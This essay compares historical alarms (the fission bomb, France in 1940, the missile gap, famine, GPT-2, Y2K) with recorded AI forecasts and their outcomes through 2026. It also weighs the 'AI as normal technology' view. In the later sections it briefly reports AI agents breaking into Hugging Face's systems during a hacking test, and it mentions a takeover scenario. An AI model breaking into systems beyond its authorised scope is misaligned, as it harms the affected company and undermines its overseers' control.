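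The argument for a bomb changed decisively in early 1940 without a new experiment. Peierls, a refugee working in Birmingham, had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. Around February, Frisch, another refugee working there, asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. They noted that earlier arguments had seemed to rule out a bomb, but that apparently nobody had seriously considered one made of pure uranium-235.

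*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) calculates that a neutron in pure uranium-235 would travel about 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. By its figures, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams. The reaction would also be fast enough to do great damage, because the number of fast neutrons would multiply by 2.7 every four billionths of a second. It could spread from a single neutron through a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. If the reaction depended on slow neutrons, the bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted.

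*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that Frisch and Peierls's analysis was fundamentally sound, but that their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. They overestimated how easily fast neutrons cause fission, which made their radius about four times too small. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass was more than eighty times too small.

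Frisch and Peierls admitted that the critical size was uncertain and proposed separating a little uranium-235 to determine it. They had no evidence that Germany was working on a bomb. Unlike Donald Rumsfeld, who later treated a lack of evidence about Iraq as proof of danger, they listed signs that British intelligence could check, including German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of the chemist who had invented the best method of separation.

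The British government set up a group of physicists, later called the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In their July 1941 report, the members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and became more convinced as they went on. The MAUD Committee (1941) raised the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb to about 25 pounds, and estimated that a £5 million factory could make three bombs a month, with the material for the first ready by the end of 1943. All these figures were too optimistic, but the conclusion of a committee that had started out doubtful and checked the work was much better evidence than the enthusiasm of the two inventors.

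### The report in the safe

Britain sent the committee's minutes and reports to Briggs in Washington and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941, Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had passed on Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, flew to the United States to find out why. Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes Oliphant as "amazed and distressed". He told the uranium committee that it had no right to work on anything but a bomb, then visited several of the country's most influential scientists.

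Briggs's colleagues had never received the warning, so they could not have ignored it. The story also makes Washington look more negligent than it was. Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, had received a draft of the report in July through the office in London, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. An American review of the same subject had just disappointed him, and the draft gave him a definite plan from scientists whom he and Roosevelt trusted. Because Bush already had the evidence, it is hard to say how much Oliphant's visit added, though many historians call it decisive.

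Bush ordered another American review to check the British results. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, before the review was finished, and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant had once thought that nobody would pay for a large project until someone had seen the heat from a chain reaction. That sight would have been a kind of fire alarm, but a few officials trusted a careful report without it, and Roosevelt approved the project almost eleven months before Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first man-made chain reaction.

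Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb could work, but the fear of a German bomb, which made their warning urgent, proved false. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not affect the war and reduced its support for the research. In late 1944 American investigators following the Allied armies found that Germany was nowhere near having a weapon. Starting early was still reasonable, because nobody in Britain could have known in 1940 that Germany would not succeed, and if it had, Britain would have had no time to catch up.

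### France in 1940

The essay *Strange defeat* (2022) points out that France had ample warning of a German attack and had spent heavily to defend against it. France surrendered six weeks after the invasion began in May 1940.

Marc Bloch, a historian of the Middle Ages, spent the campaign organising fuel for the French First Army. He wrote *Strange Defeat* that summer. In it he blamed the high command for failing to anticipate a new kind of war, and for reacting like overweight boxers thrown off balance by the first unexpected blow. Bloch later joined the Resistance and the Gestapo killed him in 1944, two years before the book was published in 1946.

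His main complaint was that staff officers who knew the Germans were advancing quickly kept choosing new positions too close to the old ones. Suppose a retreating army needs two days to prepare a new line. If the enemy advances 8 kilometres a day, a line 20 kilometres back will be ready in time. At 30 kilometres a day, the enemy will reach it on the first afternoon. After crossing the Meuse river on 13 May, German tanks covered more than 200 kilometres in a week and reached the Channel. Officers who had learned their trade in the slower battles of 1914–18 could believe every report of the German position and still plan too slowly.

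Some warnings had come much earlier. In January 1940, Charles de Gaulle, then a colonel commanding tanks, sent 80 political and military leaders a memorandum on what massed armour could do. Germany had overrun Poland a few months before, but a French general could reasonably doubt that France would fare the same way, since Poland had a poorer army and no strong allies nearby. In a 1938 map exercise, a French general had found that German troops could cross the wooded Ardennes hills and reach the Meuse in 60 hours. The high command thought this too pessimistic, but in 1940 the Germans did it in slightly less time.

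Historians accept much of Bloch's testimony about the army but are more sceptical when he traces the defeat to selfish trade unions, a complacent middle class, poor education and a failure to modernise. In his 2014 Trinity College Dublin lecture *Marc Bloch and the Strange Defeat*, John Horne calls Bloch's account of the army deeply perceptive but doubts that the failings of French society explain the collapse. He cites Julian Jackson's *The Fall of France* (2003) for the view that the outcome was closer, and depended more on chance, than Bloch allowed. Britain had many of the same weaknesses, and people would have blamed them in the same way if it had lost too.

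May (2000) goes further in *Strange Victory*, arguing that the German forces were measurably weaker than the Allied ones, even in tanks, and that Germany's own military leaders considered the attack a long-odds gamble. If he is right, French generals who expected to hold out were no more complacent than the German generals who expected them to. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review of the book, the French had prepared for a battle in central Belgium, but the Germans changed their plan. A reviewer in *America* objects that May tells a purely military story and leaves out the political and moral side of the defeat.

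May's figures make it hard to blame the defeat on new technology alone, since France had good tanks too. The Germans combined tanks, aircraft and radio to move faster, and they attacked where the French were weak. It is easier to excuse French commanders for misjudging where the attack would come than for failing to speed up after 13 May, when they had fresh evidence every day. On this point, though, Bloch is only one witness. He saw one army and admitted that he wrote in a "white heat of rage" (quoted by the History News Network).

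A letter in the Guardian in April 2026 applied Bloch's argument to AI. The best-supported part of the comparison is the danger of planning as if events still moved as slowly as they used to. Bloch's claim that a whole society had grown soft has much weaker support, and critics of almost any government could make the same claim.

### Missiles, famine and GPT-2

After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But in September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true figure seems to have been lower still,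 and the United States was ahead.

Sputnik was strong evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but it was little guide to how many they would build. American spy planes had found hardly any launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could fairly reply that the missiles might be elsewhere. In August 1960, the first successful spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier flights combined, and further satellites soon showed that the country had few long-range missiles.

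The US Air Force gave the highest estimates and wanted more missiles. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, but they competed with the Air Force for money. These interests were a reason to doubt both sides, but were not evidence of which was right.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, probably killed a few million people. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968.

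Ehrlich was right that the population was growing by about 2% a year, but his forecast also depended on how fast harvests would grow. At that rate of population growth, food per person falls by about 9% in ten years if harvests grow by 1% a year, and rises by 10% if they grow by 3%. New varieties of wheat had already given India a record harvest in 1968. One good year did not prove that the trend would last, but it was a reason not to say that the battle to feed humanity was lost.

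Fear of famine had helped attract funding for the research behind the new wheat, so earlier warnings probably did some good. The book appeared after farmers had begun planting the new varieties, so it can't have contributed to their development. A wider fear of overpopulation also contributed to some harmful policies. In 1976 and 1977, India sterilised about eight million people, many under pressure from officials.

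In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a computer program that could continue a piece of text, often fluently. The company worried that people would use it for spam or fake news, so it at first published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

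The delay brought OpenAI publicity, which some researchers accused it of seeking. But OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment and had not claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. During the nine months, outside researchers tested how convincing readers found GPT-2's writing. In one survey, readers rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's at 6.72, so the last stage of the release probably added little risk. The alarm was therefore false for GPT-2 but only premature for the technology, since people later used more capable models for spam and propaganda.

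### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. An interest program, for example, might calculate that a loan made in 1999 had lasted minus 99 years. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on checks and repairs, and few serious failures occurred when 2000 began.

This could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less but did not suffer much more than the United States. Many schools and small firms that had done very little also had no trouble that night. If unrepaired computers had been about to cause a disaster, some of these places should have had one.

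The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because countries that started late often relied less on computers, and they could use software that American companies had already repaired. Small firms could wait to fix things until they broke, which a bank or an airline could not safely do. There were also some real failures, including one in Sheffield, where an unrepaired hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

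People could cheaply check a warning about any particular system by copying the system, setting the copy's clock forward and seeing what happened. A bank whose old program failed this test knew what its repairs had prevented. Nobody could run the same test on the whole economy, and the predictions of falling aircraft and food riots had much less evidence behind them. So a contractor could be right about the payroll program and wrong about the collapse of society, and had a financial reason to encourage people to believe both warnings.

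Repairs to important systems probably prevented many expensive failures. Some of the other spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

### What separated the true alarms from the false ones

The judgements in this table use only what people could have known before the outcome.

| Warning | Mechanism | Independent confirmation | Interest of those warning | Cost of precautions |
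|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Sound, but with a critical mass far too small | Good by 1941 | Little money, but strong fear of Hitler | Tiny for the first test, huge for the bomb |
| Fast armoured attack on France | Sound | Partial: Poland and the map exercise | A tank officer wanted more tanks | High |
| Missile gap | Sound for one missile, a guess for hundreds | Weak | Military budgets and an election | Moderate for satellites, high for missiles |
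| Mass famine | Sound on population, weak on harvests | Mixed: a record harvest pointed the other way | A cause and a book to promote | Low for crop research, severe for forced sterilisation |
| GPT-2 | Plausible | Little | Publicity | A nine-month delay |
| Year 2000 | Certain for some programs, speculative for society | Good for single systems | Repair contracts | Low for a test, high for full repairs |

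All six alarms had a good mechanism behind them, so having one did not separate the true alarms from the false. The false alarms tended to go wrong when someone used the mechanism to estimate a quantity, such as the number of missiles or the size of the harvest. The prewar forecasts of bombing deaths had the same fault. But Frisch and Peierls were right to raise the alarm even though their estimate was off by a factor of more than eighty.

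Their conclusion survived such a large error because it did not depend on the exact number. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, and an aircraft could still carry it. But if the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles was even ten times too high, there was no missile gap. So it may help to ask how wrong the weakest number in a warning could be before the danger disappears, which people could have asked at the time. Asking this would not have settled the matter in 1940, because a critical mass of several tonnes would have ruled out a bomb dropped from an aircraft, and nobody had yet made the measurements needed to exclude a mass that large.

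Independent confirmation looks more useful. Three teams found neutrons from fission in early 1939, and a sceptical committee later accepted that a bomb was feasible. Repeated photography of the Soviet Union failed to reveal missiles. But confirmation often came late. To someone reviewing the fission evidence at the end of 1939, just before Frisch asked his question, the case for a bomb would have seemed to be getting weaker.

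Whether people stood to gain from a warning was a poor guide to whether it was true. De Gaulle stood to gain from more tanks and contractors from repairing computers, but de Gaulle was right about tanks and many of the contractors were right about the faults. An interest matters when it would lead someone to give the same warning whether or not it was true, because the warning is then almost no evidence. A test that other people can repeat avoids this problem.

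The cost of a precaution doesn't show whether a danger is real, but it does affect how sure people need to be before taking it. The neutron experiment, the spy satellites and the computer clock test all cost far less than the weapons or repairs under debate, and they produced better evidence than more argument would have. But a test only helps if someone is willing to believe the result, and the French map exercise changed very little even though its answer was almost exactly right.

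These cases can suggest questions to ask, but they can't show that the questions work. Two of the alarms were true and three were false, leaving out the year 2000 problem, which is hard to classify. A feature assigned to each case by tossing a coin would perfectly separate the true alarms from the false ones one time in sixteen. Someone who tried ten such features would have almost an even chance of finding at least one that seemed to work. The test of the weakest number comes from these same cases, after their outcomes were known, so it needs checking on others.

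Writers can also pick only the cases that suit their argument. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book warning about AI, retells the story of Fermi's ten per cent but leaves out the missile gap, which would have weakened its case. James Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists failed predictions of famine and other disasters and dismisses the warnings about AI as the latest panic. Lewis accepts that nuclear weapons were a real danger, but he leaves the physicists' early warnings about them off his list, although they were a past alarm that proved right.

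## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

AI forecasts with recorded dates make it harder to choose examples with hindsight. These forecasts now go back several years and include bad overestimates and underestimates of progress.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

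One surprise is weak evidence of bias. Anyone who answers 172 questions should expect a few unlikely outcomes, and the institute had good reason to publicise a striking one. But the result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', so a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 79% to 21%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides better evidence of a pattern. Both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. However, a single wrong assumption about how fast language models improve could have caused all three errors, so they were not really separate mistakes.

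The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked what the best AI would score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The apparent error of almost five years is based on a test of only 15 problems, where a score of 14% means about two solved and 33% means five. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Even so, the experts had expected AI to need another four years to get from two problems to five.

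In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, devised this measure. It rates the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour completes 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. When the survey began on 20 April, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the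 experts'.

The experts' median forecast of growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), about six and a half months for a similar measure. But progress had sped up. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, which would give about six hours by December, well above the experts' median.

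Scores on other benchmarks also rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 gives an AI unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. The top tier of FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs, has very hard mathematics problems.

| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, top tier | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
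| METR's 50% time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |

The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the benchmark's problems between them, but no correction could account for a gap that large. Nearly all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came within six months.

### Forecasts that were too high

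In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, they publicly graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had forecast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing about 80% of the finished code at Anthropic, according to company figures cited in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). The share at most other firms was presumably much lower. AI's share of code rose enormously, as Amodei predicted, but more slowly than he expected.

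On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. This is weak evidence that forecasters had been too excited. Someone who gives an event the same chance every year will always expect it the same number of years ahead, so her date slips by eleven months in eleven months even if she learns nothing. The question also requires a single system to pass a particular set of tests, including an old video game, so the date could slip because nobody had entered a system.

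The boldest forecasts have come from people who run AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's paper on its first surveys, found that nearly all the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than these leaders, who warned that superintelligence was imminent. The record so far suggests that progress has been faster than the panel's typical expert predicted and slower than AI 2027 predicted, but those two forecasts are far apart.

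### Whether forecasters learned from their errors

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't know which way her next revision will go. If she expects to bring forward her predicted date for an AI milestone next year, she should bring it forward now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign of underreaction.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will outperform people at every task. In 2022, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. In a later round it was 2042. Both revisions brought the date forward, but two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The respondents also differ from round to round, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that any individual learned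 anything.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the passage of time did. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for machines being able to do every job. The answers are 69 years apart, although the two achievements are nearly the same. A survey this sensitive to phrasing can show which way opinion is moving, but its dates are not very reliable.

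The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On its scale, a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, rates 7, a technology of the century, such as electricity, rates 8, and agriculture rates 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their forecast by no more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

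This change may have been the right size, though it looks small for nine months in which AI beat several of the panel's own forecasts. A high score on a programming test is only weak evidence about society in 2040, and experts who already expected AI to have an effect like electricity's had less to revise. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, as people should if they were more surprised.

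The forecasts of test results are harder to defend. The panel underestimated results on the programming test in late 2025, and a few months later it again assumed slow growth when forecasting time horizons. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since the system must beat a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The forecast is also for the panel's agreement, which may come some years after such a system first exists.

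The *AI 2027* forecasters have continued to revise their timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gave slightly earlier dates. The forecasters had found that their predictions for 2025 were too fast, but they evidently did not conclude that they should keep pushing their dates later.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The largest forecast revisions of 2026 came in November. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace, which counted against scenarios in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

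*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. People still directed the research, and AI mainly assisted them.

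The two findings conflict less than they seem. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a document for the model Haiku 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Someone who asks only whether the pace has doubled will get the same "no" at 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7, and may think nothing is happening.

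The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated that as very weak evidence.

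Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that METR has close ties to the industry. A company about to sell shares gains by appearing to accelerate. But Anthropic also had something to lose, because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it had told investors it "may imminently meet", according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026).

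In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the acceleration surprised METR's own team, which had not expected much. It also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who worries a great deal about AI but had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks that anyone who had to change their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier. He concedes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. His judgment is still too harsh, because people who had no access to unreleased models were not complacent for failing to allow for them fully.

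He also calculates that a doubling by October 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario may therefore have underestimated the speed of this change, even though it overestimated progress in 2025.

A pace that has doubled may not keep rising. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5%, which produces another 2.5%, and so on. The gains level off at a total of 20%. They grow without limit only if each improvement produces another at least as large. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggested to sustain itself. He wrote before METR's report, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be making the same mistake. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the following year, but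 was not confident about that.

Nobody knows whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found in October that the leading companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much it speeds up the rest.

### Why a test score is a poor sign of danger

Most of these forecasts concern tests, which are easy to score. As signs of danger, though, high scores often have low diagnosticity.

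A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch declared the top tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, because even a model ten times as capable could score hardly any higher. Time horizons have a similar problem, since METR has too few very long tasks and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. These measures tend to fail when forecasters most need to know whether progress is speeding up.

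Some tests also contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59% of those, or at least 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. A perfect programmer might therefore have scored no more than about 84% without cheating. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

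The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that included memory features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one may better indicate what a determined user could get out of the model.

The hardest problem is judging how well test results predict what happens in practice. Language models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI for tasks that together resemble the steps needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people with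 AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it.

This is only partly reassuring, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate put their success at about 1.4 times that of the others, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The participants used models from the middle of 2025, and no one has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, so the trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with AI now. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, since the participants were novices. It is still good evidence that test scores had exaggerated what a beginner could do with AI in the summer of 2025.

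### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for doubting that high scores will quickly change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they place AI in the same class as electricity, computers and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably transform society over decades, as those technologies did, while people remain in control of it.

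They argue that a new technology changes society in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and society reorganises around them. The first step can be sudden, but the later ones depend on training, regulation and habit. American factories got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

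Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor think that tests of AI mislead people in a similar way. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can recall law, but most of a lawyer's work is harder to grade.

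Figures from 2026 mostly support the forecasts of slow adoption. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

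These figures could miss rapid change, because a firm that uses AI once a week counts the same as one that depends on it. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, so new and existing customers together were paying for far more AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say researchers should measure how intensively people use AI. The Census figure doesn't measure this, so it is weak evidence about the pace of change.

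Longer time horizons don't refute the theory that AI is a normal technology, since it allows for fast progress in the laboratory. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Anyone who abandoned the view because of GPT-6 Astra might have misunderstood it too. Their position is consistent, but it means that the evidence people argue about most can hardly count for or against their main claim.

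The incidents of 2026 are a more serious test of the original essay's claim that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and that the speed of progress in the laboratory is therefore not directly relevant. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in did not depend on organisations such as hospitals or law firms first reorganising themselves to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a way to reach the internet is already a kind of deployment. If so, deployment can happen before anyone outside the company has adopted the technology, and slow adoption does not protect against the risks of that deployment.

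The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but rejects their account of risk. He thinks AI is abnormal because new dangers keep emerging that even its developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that their reasons for expecting slow change at work were never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Against misuse, they rely on society's ability to strengthen its defences. That is a fair clarification, but it makes the history of electricity much less reassuring than readers may have thought. The speed of progress in the laboratory plainly affects whether defences will improve fast enough.

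Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be why some readers like it, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

Their position has also become more conditional. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Five days after METR's report, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of this. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents produced in their first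 trial.

Both findings can be true because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks. Another reason is that Kapoor and colleagues ask whether AI can do research alone, while METR found that Anthropic had sped up largely because AI was helping people do research. A company could double its pace, and perhaps double it again, with agents that still can't write an acceptable paper. The rejected papers are therefore better evidence against AI replacing researchers soon than against AI research accelerating.

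### Other reference classes

James Lewis of CSIS counts AI among technological panics. He cites as a failed alarm a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis contrasts this with the 7 million people Covid-19 killed in three years, but that figure covers only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer to the truth than Lewis allows.

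In a second essay, CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis compares fears about AI with the witchcraft scares of the seventeenth century, which many educated people endorsed. He is right that endorsement by prominent people is weak evidence. But claims about AI capabilities, unlike accusations of witchcraft, can be tested publicly. For example, anyone can look up GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Lewis also concludes that people are bad at predicting technology. If so, that is also a reason to doubt his own prediction that AI will be one more step in two centuries of automation.

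A milder version of his argument is that the latest warnings are nothing new. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that people have predicted humanity's destruction by AI for years. Anyone who predicted in 2014 that AI would kill everybody by 2020 was wrong, but the prediction that AI would become dangerous once it could do its designers' work has not yet been tested.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that extinction by AI, like an alien attack, is a risk invented by science fiction. He considers biological warfare a real risk. But the two dangers overlap, since part of the worry about AI is that it could make biological weapons easier to build. AI has also been caught breaking into a company's computers, in the incident at Hugging Face. That incident is a long way from extinction, but it should have made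 the threat from AI seem at least slightly more realistic than an alien attack.

The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, that AI will be at least as important as the Industrial Revolution and will happen much faster, though he admits to enormous uncertainty. If he is right about the speed, the slow adoption of earlier technologies such as electricity is a poor guide to how long people will have to adjust, even though AI belongs to the same family of technologies.

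Warnings about nuclear weapons are a more frightening comparison, but Kapoor and Narayanan give a good reason to be careful with it. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be guarded, whereas the main techniques of AI are public and rivals can catch up within months. The comparison may therefore be a bad guide to controlling AI, even if it is a fair warning of how much harm a new technology can do.

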